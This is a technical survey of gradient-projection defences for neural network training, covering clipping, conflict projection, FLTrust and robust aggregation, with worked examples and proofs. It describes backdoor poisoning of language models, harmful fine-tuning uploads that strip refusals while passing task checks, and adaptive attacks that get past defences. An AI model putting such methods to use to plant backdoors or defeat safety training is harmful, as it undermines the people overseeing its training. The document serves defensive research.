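# Gradient projection as a defence in neural network training: what it guarantees and where it fails

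## How an adversary can reach training, and what counts as a guarantee

Gradient projection defences are methods for training neural networks on data or gradients that the trainer does not fully trust. A network learns from gradients, which specify how to adjust its internal numbers, so an adversary who corrupts some of the data or gradients can steer what it learns. The defences alter each gradient before the network uses it. Some shorten a gradient that is too long, some remove a direction from it, and others discard the part that conflicts with a gradient the trainer trusts. Researchers have tried them on training runs shared between strangers' computers, on poisoned or mislabelled data, on image classifiers, and on language models that customers fine-tune. How much protection they give depends on where the adversary gets in and on what counts as protection, since researchers use the word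 "robust" for several different things.

### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) assembles one from units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights and biases are the network's adjustable numbers, called its parameters. We write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters, which has billions of entries in a large language model, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$.

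Training needs a score for how wrong an output is. That score is the loss $\ell$, for example the squared difference between the output and the correct answer $y$. Averaged over $N$ training examples it becomes

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

and training is the search for parameters that make $L$ small. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, this average is a substitute. The trainer wants low loss on everything the model might meet, but has only a sample. If an adversary has tampered with the sample, the average changes with it, and the training algorithm will lower the wrong average just as efficiently as the right one.

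The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way, again and again:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\,g_t .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. The gradient over all the data takes too much computation to find at every step, so in practice $g_t$ is estimated from a small random subset, called a minibatch. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. All the defences in this family replace $g_t$ with a corrected vector and leave the rest of training unchanged.

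### Four ways in

A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, how much of it, and what they know about the defence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For gradient defences, an adversary's access to training can be considered at four places.

**Inputs to the finished model.** Here the adversary leaves training alone and waits. They take an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and add a small change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, so that the model gets the answer wrong. The damage is a mistake on an input that a person would still read correctly, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. Training comes into it because the usual response is adversarial training, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as a problem with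 two layers:

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),y_i\big).$$

At each step the trainer searches for the most harmful perturbation, then adjusts the parameters to withstand it. No adversary has tampered with these gradients, but the trainer's own goals can conflict, because resisting perturbations tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

**Training examples and labels.** Poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The adversary may control both the examples and their labels, or only the examples. In NIST's example of the second case, anyone can submit files used to train a malware classifier, but anti-virus software labels them. Threat models also differ in how they limit the changes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) separates bounded attacks, which can change each example only by a limited amount,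 from unbounded attacks, which can rewrite examples completely but only a small number of them.

The adversary may want the model to fail in general, to fail only on a few chosen inputs, or to have a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the adversary picked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so anyone who measures the threat as a percentage of the data will tend to underrate it.

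**Gradients from other machines.** Large training runs often split the work among machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients it receives and updates the model. A Byzantine worker can send anything. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), Byzantine workers can also collude and see every message that honest workers exchange with the server. A worker with poisoned data is more constrained, since it follows the protocol and has to choose its corrupted data before training starts.

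Open training runs already exist. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely. A validator scored contributions by whether they lowered the loss on small batches of data, and the system rescaled each update relative to the median length so that no single participant could dominate. An adversary in such a run may want to wreck the model or plant something in it, such as a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious participant could insert a backdoor in a run that splits the model itself between machines. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after later safety training.

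By some measures, forged gradients are less of a step up from poisoned data than one might expect. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best learning guarantees gradient methods can achieve against Byzantine workers, which can send forged gradients, are also optimal against data poisoning, even though the Byzantine adversary is strictly stronger. However, Boudou and colleagues found that Byzantine workers do provably more harm to performance on unseen data. A defender therefore gains something from knowing that workers compute their gradients correctly, even when the data may be poisoned.

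**Fine-tuning data from a customer.** Companies that sell access to language models often let customers upload examples, then train the model a little further on them. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), providers implicitly assume that the model will still refuse dangerous requests afterwards. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe an upload that mixes ordinary task data with harmful requests paired with compliant answers, in a proportion the provider does not know. The attacker controls only the upload. They want a model that answers harmful requests but still does the stated task well, so that a provider who checks only task accuracy will notice nothing. Even without an attacker, harmless domain data can weaken refusals.

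Which defences are possible depends on what the defender controls. Akram and colleagues assume the provider can act only before the customer's data arrives. *Antibody* (2026) assumes the provider fully controls the fine-tuning process. Any method that corrects gradients during fine-tuning needs this second assumption. A developer who has published the model's weights cannot make it, because someone else then runs the training.

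A defence at one of these entry points may give no protection at another. Zhao gives the example of adversarial training, which can make a classifier more robust to small changes in its inputs without detecting a backdoor in its training set.

### Noise, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Training works even though minibatch gradients are wrong at nearly every step, because the errors point in no consistent direction and largely cancel. If the examples are drawn independently, a batch a hundred times larger has about a tenth of the typical error.

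An adversary's errors need not cancel when gradients are averaged. Suppose ten workers each report a gradient for a single parameter, and nine honest ones send roughly $1$. If the tenth sends $-19$, the average is about $(9-19)/10=-1$, and the model takes a full step in the wrong direction. In general, if one of $n$ workers sees the other gradients, it can make the average equal any vector $v$ by sending $nv$ minus their sum. If nothing limits the size of a gradient, one worker in ten thousand can do this as easily as one in ten. The basic reason for clipping, which caps each gradient's length, is to limit this influence.

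Clipping stops a worker who sends $-19$, but not one who knows about clipping and sends gradients just under the cap that all push the same way. An adaptive attack, which someone designs with the defence in mind, is a much stronger test than an attack fixed before its designer saw the defence. NIST notes that motivated adversaries can get past filters for hostile updates by adding constraints to the optimisation problem that generates the attack, and that clipping may reduce the harm but does not remove it.

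The best recent evidence on how much adaptation matters comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences meant to stop malicious prompts from hijacking language models or extracting harmful answers. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the defences, which mark or repeat the trusted part of a prompt, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks; an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. These defences act on prompts rather than gradients, so the numbers do not carry over, but researchers evaluating a gradient defence can just as easily make the mistake of relying on fixed attacks.

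Theorists often go to the other extreme and assume an adversary with almost no limits. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows the data, the architecture and the parameter values at every iteration, and who may change objectives during training. It still assumes that poisoned examples take the same places in the minibatches as the originals. A guarantee applies only under the stated threat model, including details like this one.

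### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A convergence guarantee is about the training process. A typical one for neural networks has the form

$$\min_{t<T}\ \mathbb E\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2\ \le\ r(T)+\Delta^2,$$

where $r(T)$ shrinks towards zero as the number of steps $T$ grows and $L$ is the average loss on the honest participants' data. The quantity $\Delta$ is the error floor: below that gradient size there is no promise of further progress, however long training runs. A small gradient means that the ground is nearly flat, which for a neural network need not mean that the loss is low. Boudou and colleagues use a stronger version that bounds how far the final loss exceeds the best achievable. They also recall that no algorithm can offer that in general once half or more of the workers are hostile. The fraction at which a guarantee collapses is its breakdown point.

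A certificate is a proof that no attack within the threat model can change a given prediction. For perturbed inputs, this means that the model gives the same answer everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For poisoning, it means that training on any permitted corruption of the data would produce a model that gives the same answer on $x$. Certificates tend to be conservative, so a method may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact safe.

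The attack score is the share of tested attacks that a model withstood in experiments. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed a better attack. Under a given threat model, attack tests therefore give an upper bound on robustness, while valid certificates give a lower bound. When the bounds are far apart, the model's true robustness could be anywhere between them.

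### A classifier that converges perfectly and carries a backdoor

A toy spam filter reads two numbers from each message. The first, $x_1$, summarises the ordinary evidence and is $+1$ for legitimate mail and $-1$ for spam. The second, $x_2$, is $1$ if a rare code word appears and $0$ otherwise. The filter computes $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, delivers the message if $s$ is positive and blocks it if $s$ is negative. Its loss is $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, with $y=+1$ for mail it should deliver and $-1$ for mail it should block.

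There are 1,000 training messages, none of which originally contains the code word. An adversary rewrites ten of them as spam that contains the code word and carries the label "legitimate". The parameters $w_1=1$, $w_2=2$ now fit every message. Clean messages score exactly $+1$ or $-1$, matching their labels, and the poisoned ones score $-1+2=+1$, which matches their false label. The loss and its gradient are therefore both zero. Since the loss is convex and this point is its only minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will converge to it from any start, with an error floor of zero.

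With a learning rate of $1$ and both parameters starting at zero, a single step gives $w_1=0.98$ and $w_2=0.01$. The filter then already classifies all clean mail correctly and still blocks spam with the code word. The backdoor starts working at step 70, when $w_2$ overtakes $w_1$, and gets stronger as training converges further.

The backdoored filter minimises both the average training loss, which includes the poison, and the loss on the honest data alone. Theorems about hostile participants concern the honest data, so they do not rule out the backdoor either. On the 990 clean messages the average loss is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, which does not depend on $w_2$. These messages never contain the code word, so they do not constrain how the filter responds to it. The filter will also score 100% on fresh clean mail and on any attack test that omits the code word.

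A certificate would have to cover the message the adversary cares about, which is spam containing the code word. If the adversary had left the ten messages as ordinary clean mail, $w_2$ would have stayed at zero and the filter would have blocked that spam with a score of $-1$. After the rewriting, the filter delivers it with a score of $+1$. No valid certificate can therefore guarantee that prediction against ten altered messages.

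## Projecting a gradient: what is removed and what remains

The poison in the spam filter reached the parameters through gradients, so a defender could try to correct those gradients before each step. Most of these corrections are projections, which replace a vector with the nearest one in a chosen set. For clipping, the set contains all vectors no longer than some limit. For subspace projection, it contains all combinations of chosen directions, and for conflict projection, it contains all vectors that do not point against a reference vector. The choice of set determines which harms the correction removes and which it leaves.

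### Clipping and subspace projection

Let $\|g\|$ be the length of a gradient $g$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping with limit $c$ gives

$$\mathrm{clip}_c(g)=g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Clipping leaves a gradient shorter than $c$ unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length $c$ without changing its direction. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed it in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* to protect networks that process sequences, where gradients can suddenly become enormous. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, clipping is now almost standard in training large language models. It shrinks the harmful and useful parts of a long gradient by the same factor.

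Subspace projection needs a list of directions. Put $k$ of them, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, into the columns of a matrix $P$. Then

$$PP^{\top}g \quad\text{and}\quad (I-PP^{\top})g$$

are the part of $g$ that lies in those directions and the part that lies outside them. The parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to $\|g\|^2$. A defender who believes that useful learning happens in a few known directions keeps the first part. One who has identified harmful directions keeps the second.

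Random projection is a poor way to keep useful gradients or remove harmful ones, because it treats both alike. In a model with $d$ parameters, projecting a gradient onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace keeps on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length. CENSOR, a privacy defence, randomly projects gradients to stop others from reconstructing the training data, but only early in training. *SVDefense* (2025) argues that leaving the projection on would discard too much information for the model to learn well. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) avoids this problem by using random projection only to compare gradients with a trusted one. The comparison still works because random projection roughly preserves distances, and the server then updates the model with the full gradients.

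### Conflict projection

This operation comes from research on forgetting. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to lose the earlier ones, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed a remedy, GEM, in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. The trainer stores some examples from each earlier task $k$ and computes the gradient $g_k$ on them. A small step $-\gamma g$ changes the loss on task $k$ by about $-\gamma\, g\cdot g_k$, so the loss should rise when $g\cdot g_k$ is negative. If this inner product is negative for any earlier task, GEM replaces $g$ with the nearest vector $\tilde g$ that satisfies $\tilde g\cdot g_k\ge 0$ for all of them.

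To find that vector, GEM solves a small optimisation problem at every conflicting step, with one variable per earlier task. On twenty rotated-digit recognition tasks, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 after one pass through the data, against 0.53 for the same network without it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks. The first assumption makes the guarantee first-order, meaning it holds for an infinitesimally small step and ignores curvature.

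Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the many constraints with one. They draw a random batch from all the stored examples and use its average gradient as a single reference $r$, which gives a formula that needs no solver:

$$\tilde g=\begin{cases} g-\dfrac{g\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r & \text{if } g\cdot r<0,\\[2mm] g & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

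Most defences borrow this version, which needs far less computation than GEM but protects only the average loss over the old tasks. Suppose two old tasks have gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so that their average is $(1,0)$. A new gradient $(1,0)$ does not conflict with the average, so the projection leaves it unchanged, even though it raises the loss on the second task.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, applied the idea to tasks that a network learns at the same time. When two gradients conflict, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them is negative, their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient its component along the other and adds the results. For two convex losses, they proved that PCGrad with a small enough step converges either to the optimum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, so both projections are zero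 and training stops.

Projecting each gradient against the other makes sense when both tasks are legitimate, but a defender should not do it. An adversary could send $-r$, and the projections would reduce both that gradient and the trusted gradient $r$ to zero. Defences therefore project only the untrusted gradient, which removes $-r$ and leaves the trusted gradient unchanged.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights on the task losses from step to step. The one-sided version has the same property. When $g$ conflicts with $r$, the corrected gradient is $g+\lambda r$ with $\lambda=|g\cdot r|/\|r\|^2$. The defence therefore adds just enough of the trusted gradient to cancel the predicted damage to the trusted loss, and it uses no other information about what might be harmful.

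### One corrupted gradient, three corrections

Take a model with two parameters, a reference $r=(1,0)$ and a corrupted gradient $g=(-2,5)$, whose length is $\sqrt{29}\approx5.39$. The reference is the gradient of a trusted loss. Suppose that the defender also cares about a second loss, with gradient $(0,-1)$, which the trusted examples do not measure. A small step with learning rate $\gamma$ then has these effects:

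| Correction | Gradient used | Change in trusted loss | Change in unmeasured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(-2,\,5)$ | $+2\gamma$ | $+5\gamma$ |
| Clipping, $c=2$ | $(-0.74,\,1.86)$ | $+0.74\gamma$ | $+1.86\gamma$ |
| Subspace projection, keeping $r$'s direction | $(-2,\,0)$ | $+2\gamma$ | $0$ |
| Subspace projection, removing $r$'s direction | $(0,\,5)$ | $0$ | $+5\gamma$ |
| Conflict projection | $(0,\,5)$ | $0$ | $+5\gamma$ |

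Clipping cuts both kinds of harm by 63%. Conflict projection removes the harm along $r$ but not the unmeasured harm at right angles to it. Removing $r$'s direction gives the same result here, but it would also turn a helpful gradient such as $(2,5)$, which conflict projection would leave unchanged, into $(0,5)$. Conflict projection followed by clipping to length 2 gives $(0,2)$, which does slightly more unmeasured harm than clipping alone.

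Such a blind spot arises easily. Suppose the owner of the spam filter has some trusted clean messages, whose gradient is always $(w_1-1,\,0)$ because they lack the code word. The gradient of a poisoned message is $(w_1-w_2+1,\ w_2-w_1-1)$. Applying conflict projection to each message separately sets the first entry of the poisoned gradients to zero but leaves the second entry, which builds the backdoor, unchanged. If the owner instead applies it only to the average gradient over all 1,000 messages, with the same start and learning rate as before, that average never conflicts with the trusted gradient, so the filter learns the backdoor as quickly as it would without the defence.

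In large models, the part of the gradient that conflict projection removes can be tiny. The component of $g$ along $r$ has length $|\cos\phi|\,\|g\|$, where $\phi$ is the angle between them, so the projection removes a fraction $\cos^2\phi$ of the squared length. At a cosine of $-0.05$ that fraction is 0.25%, and the corrected gradient keeps 99.87% of its original length. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which applies conflict projection to language model fine-tuning, reports a cosine of $-0.05$ when a quarter of the customer's data was harmful. When all of it was harmful, the cosine was $-0.16$, at which projection removes 2.6% of the squared length. The removed component contains the gradient's whole first-order effect on the trusted loss, so it can matter more than its size suggests. But the defence leaves the rest of the gradient unchecked, and *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that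 attackers can find effective harmful updates orthogonal to whichever directions a defence constrains.

### Where the reference comes from

Each correction depends on a reference from outside the gradient, which may be a length limit, a direction or a subspace. An adversary who can influence the reference can also influence the correction. Much of the work on such references concerns federated learning, in which workers, or clients, keep their data private and send only model updates to a server. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) sorts federated defences by technique, into those that measure distances between updates, those that use robust statistics such as medians, and those that use a trusted dataset. Sorting them by the source of the reference is more useful for working out what an adversary would have to corrupt.

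Other workers are the most convenient source of a reference, since the server already has their gradients. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses these gradients to set the clipping limit. With $n$ workers, of whom at most $f$ are hostile, the server takes the $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$ longest gradients and shortens them to the length of the next longest. For 13 workers and 3 attackers, $k$ is 4. At least two of the five longest gradients must then be honest, so the limit cannot exceed the length of some honest gradient. A fixed limit is not tied to the current gradients in this way. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits with 13 workers, a fixed limit of 2 stopped attackers who reversed their gradients but failed completely against attackers who trained on wrong labels. However, any reference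 built from the other workers requires a bound on how many of them are hostile.

The server can also look to earlier steps. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain why memory helps. An attacker can hide a small push inside the ordinary noise of minibatch gradients, where no check on a single round will find it, and repeat the push until it has moved the model a long way. If the server instead uses each worker's running average, known as momentum, the noise tends to cancel while the repeated push does not. Karimireddy and colleagues combine this with centred clipping, which limits how far each gradient $g_i$ can pull the result away from a starting guess $v$:

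$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-v\|}\right).$$

In the earlier case, nine workers send $1$ and one sends $-19$. Ordinary clipping at $1$ gives an average of $0.8$. Centred clipping, with $v=1$ from the previous step and $\tau=1$, gives $0.9$, and a smaller $\tau$ would limit the attacker further. $\tau$ only has to be large enough to allow for the differences between honest workers' gradients, which may be much smaller than the gradients themselves.

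The starting guess $v$ may be wrong. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023), which also starts from the previous aggregate, bounds the error when at most a tenth of the messages are hostile. In this bound, each repetition of the formula multiplies the squared error inherited from $v$ by $9.7$ times the hostile fraction. The inherited squared error therefore roughly halves each time at 5% hostile, but shrinks by only 3% at 10%. Attackers can use history too. In *XFED* (2026), malicious clients use the successive models the server sends them to work out how large an update it is likely to accept, without seeing anyone else's gradients.

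A longer record of the training trajectory can provide a subspace instead of a single vector. The trainer saves the parameters at many points, finds the few directions that account for most of the movement, and uses them as the columns of $P$. This method needs no trusted examples, but it assumes that clean data caused most of the recorded movement.

### FLTrust and the trusted sample

A small trusted dataset gives the defender a reference that hostile workers cannot touch. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect about 100 clean examples and compute its own update $g_0$ on them in each round. Each client's update $g_i$ receives a trust score equal to its cosine with $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average:

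$$g=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\dfrac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad s_i=\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big).$$

With $g_0=(1,0)$, the corrupted gradient $(-2,5)$ has a cosine of $-0.37$, so FLTrust gives it no weight and discards the harmful orthogonal component that conflict projection would have kept. An adaptive attacker would send a gradient that partly agrees with $g_0$. If nine honest clients point exactly along $g_0$ and the tenth sends a gradient at 45 degrees to it, the average drifts sideways by about 5% of $\|g_0\|$. Averaging with clients that agree with the server dilutes the attacker's influence but does not remove it.

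Cao and colleagues tested each part of the rule on handwritten digits, with a fifth of the clients malicious. Under every attack, the full method had an error rate of 0.05 or 0.06, which rose to at least 0.90 when they allowed negative weights. Without rescaling, the error reached 0.94 when attackers inflated their updates. Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error of 0.21, so using the clients' updates improved the model considerably even though some clients were malicious. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a wider gap for a related method, with 60% of clients training on flipped labels. With 100 trusted images, the method reached an accuracy of 0.894, compared with at most 0.287 for training on those images alone.

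The theory behind FLTrust is weaker than these experiments. Cao and colleagues bound the distance to the best model for any number of malicious clients, assuming a strongly convex loss and trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. At each step, the bound multiplies the initial distance by at least $\sqrt{1-\mu^2/4L^2}+2\alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The square root is the usual convergence rate for $\alpha=\mu/2L^2$, but at this learning rate the sum exceeds 1, so the bound grows. The underlying difficulty can be seen when every client is malicious. They can all send the same gradient with a cosine similarity of $0.01$ to $g_0$. Dividing by the total trust score restores it to full length, so the model takes a full-sized step almost perpendicular to the trusted direction. On a bowl-shaped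 loss, such a step can move the model away from the minimum.

Even with mostly honest clients, the trusted sample has to resemble the data that they hold. Cao and colleagues varied this by drawing more and more of the trusted images from a single class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rates were:

| Share of trusted images from one class | Error without attack | Error under adaptive attack |
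|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Guessing would give an error of 0.90. The 60% row is the most worrying for a defender because the model looks almost normal until someone attacks it. A plausible explanation is that a skewed $g_0$ mostly reflects one class, so honest clients with other data lose trust while an attacker who imitates $g_0$ gains it. In *XFED*, FLTrust was the most consistent of the defences tested, but accuracy on shopping data still fell from 73.91% to 61.9% as this bias rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

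Some mismatches do less damage. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, changing the appearance of the trusted images slowed training but didn't prevent convergence, although the test used a fixed label-flipping attack. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested another trusted-reference method on CIFAR-100. With 5% of its trusted data corrupted, the method was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. It also beat FLTrust when its trusted set lacked three of the hundred classes, though that is a mild skew.

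When clients differ greatly, a single sample may not represent them all. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) therefore gives each group of similar clients its own intermediate server to compute trust locally, and reports an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. The drawback is that someone must collect clean data for every group.

### Similar names, different methods

Projected gradient descent projects a position, not a gradient. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe its use for finding inputs that fool a classifier:

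$$x_{i+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_i-\alpha\nabla_x \mathcal L(x_i)\big).$$

The attacker takes an ordinary gradient step on the input, and the projection $\Pi_S$ then moves the result back into the allowed set $S$. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and may change by at most 0.03, a step to 0.56 is projected back to 0.53. Trainers can constrain parameters in the same way, but the projection does not alter a corrupted gradient update that keeps the parameters inside the allowed set.

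A penalty on gradient size adds a term to the loss that grows when some gradient has an undesirable size, and this can move the minimum. Clipping the full gradient changes the length of a step but not the points where the gradient is zero. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping for gradients that explode and a penalty for gradients that vanish. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explains that their penalty is smallest when the derivative keeps the same size as it passes back through the network.

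Gradient masking makes tests overstate a model's robustness. The model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction, so attacks that rely on them fail, but other attacks still succeed.

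## What is proved when some gradients are hostile

The corrections described so far all leave some error in the gradient, so a defender needs to know how much error training can tolerate. A few lines of algebra give a basic answer. Most theorems about Byzantine workers refine this answer and differ mainly in how they bound the error.

### From gradient error to an error floor

Let $F$ be the average loss on the honest workers' data. Suppose $F$ is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. ($L$ is now a limit on curvature, not a loss.) Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above a straight-line prediction:

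$$F(\theta')\le F(\theta)+\nabla F(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)+\frac L2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

The server steps along $g=\nabla F(\theta)+e$, where the error $e$ has length at most $\zeta$ but can point anywhere. Put $\theta'=\theta-\gamma g$ and choose a learning rate $\gamma\le 1/L$, so that $L\gamma^2\le\gamma$. Then

$$F(\theta')\le F(\theta)-\gamma\,\nabla F\cdot g+\frac\gamma2\|g\|^2=F(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\nabla F\|^2+\frac\gamma2\|g-\nabla F\|^2,$$

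where the equality comes from completing the square. Since $g-\nabla F$ is the error, each step satisfies

$$F(\text{new})\le F(\text{old})-\frac\gamma2\|\nabla F\|^2+\frac\gamma2\zeta^2 .$$

The loss must therefore fall whenever the true gradient is longer than $\zeta$. Adding up the inequality over $T$ steps cancels the intermediate losses. The last loss cannot be below the minimum $F^*$, so

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{2(F_0-F^*)}{\gamma T}+\zeta^2 .$$

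With $F_0-F^*=1$, $\gamma=0.1$, $T=1000$ and $\zeta=0.2$, the bound is $0.02+0.04=0.06$, so the gradient at some step has norm at most $\sqrt{0.06}\approx0.24$. Training for a million steps would reduce the first term to almost zero, but the second would stay at $0.04$. The bound on the gradient norm therefore cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, which equals $\zeta$.

*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) uses a constant error to show that a better proof could not remove the floor. If $F(\theta)=\theta^2/2$ and the adversary always adds $-0.2$ to the gradient, training settles at $\theta=0.2$, where the true gradient and the error cancel. In the paper's analysis, ordinary minibatch noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\gamma L\sigma^2$ to the bound. Lowering the learning rate $\gamma$ reduces this term but not $\zeta^2$.

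Ajalloeian and Stich also show that the loss can grow without limit even when the gradient stays below the floor. In their example, the loss equals $|x|$ outside a small region around zero, and an adversary subtracts 2 from every gradient. Starting from $x>1$, the true slope is 1 but the server receives $-1$, so it keeps moving $x$ away from the minimum. The theorem still holds, because a gradient of 1 is below the floor of 2. A further assumption, such as $\|\nabla F\|^2\ge2\mu(F-F^*)$ for some $\mu>0$, rules this out, and the excess loss then eventually falls to $\zeta^2/2\mu$ or less. Neural networks need not satisfy this assumption.

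### Robust aggregation and the limit of one half

To use the inequality, a defender has to bound $\zeta$ when $f$ of $n$ workers are Byzantine. The server replaces the average with a robust aggregation rule $A$, such as the median of each entry. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure the quality of a rule with a single number. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them with average $\bar g_S$,

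$$\|A(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2 .$$

The condition covers every such set because the server cannot identify the honest workers. If the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average is at most $G^2$, the aggregation error satisfies $\zeta^2\le\kappa G^2$, and this bound can be substituted directly into the descent inequality. In practice the server must also choose which model to keep without access to the true gradients. *Fixing by Mixing* keeps the model whose aggregated gradient had the smallest norm, which raises the bound on the squared gradient norm to $4\kappa G^2$.

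No rule can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily small. Suppose $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ send 1. The zeros might be the honest group, and since they agree exactly, the rule must output 0. But the honest group might instead be the $f$ ones with $n-2f$ of the zeros. Their average is $f/(n-f)$ and their variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, so an output of 0 forces

$$\kappa\ge\frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2}=\frac f{n-2f}.$$

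This grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$. When exactly half the gradients are hostile, either the zeros or the ones could be the whole honest group, so the rule would have to output both 0 and 1. When more than half are hostile, the attackers can also imitate a consistent honest majority. Tolerating half or more hostile gradients requires outside information, such as the trusted sample in FLTrust.

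Existing rules differ widely in how close they come to the lower bound. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, list proven coefficients for several, including a relative of centred clipping. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest neighbour mixing, which first replaces each gradient with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included, and then applies an ordinary rule. If that rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. For 100 workers these formulas give:

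| Rule | $\kappa$ with 1 hostile | $\kappa$ with 20 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Relative of centred clipping | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median after mixing | 0.41 | 16 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Its coefficient stays near 4 even with only one attacker, because a median can differ from an average when there are none. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this problem on handwritten digits, with no attackers and each class half as common as the one before. Models trained with the median rules learned only the two most common classes and stopped at 75% accuracy. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values in each entry before averaging, did not have this limit.

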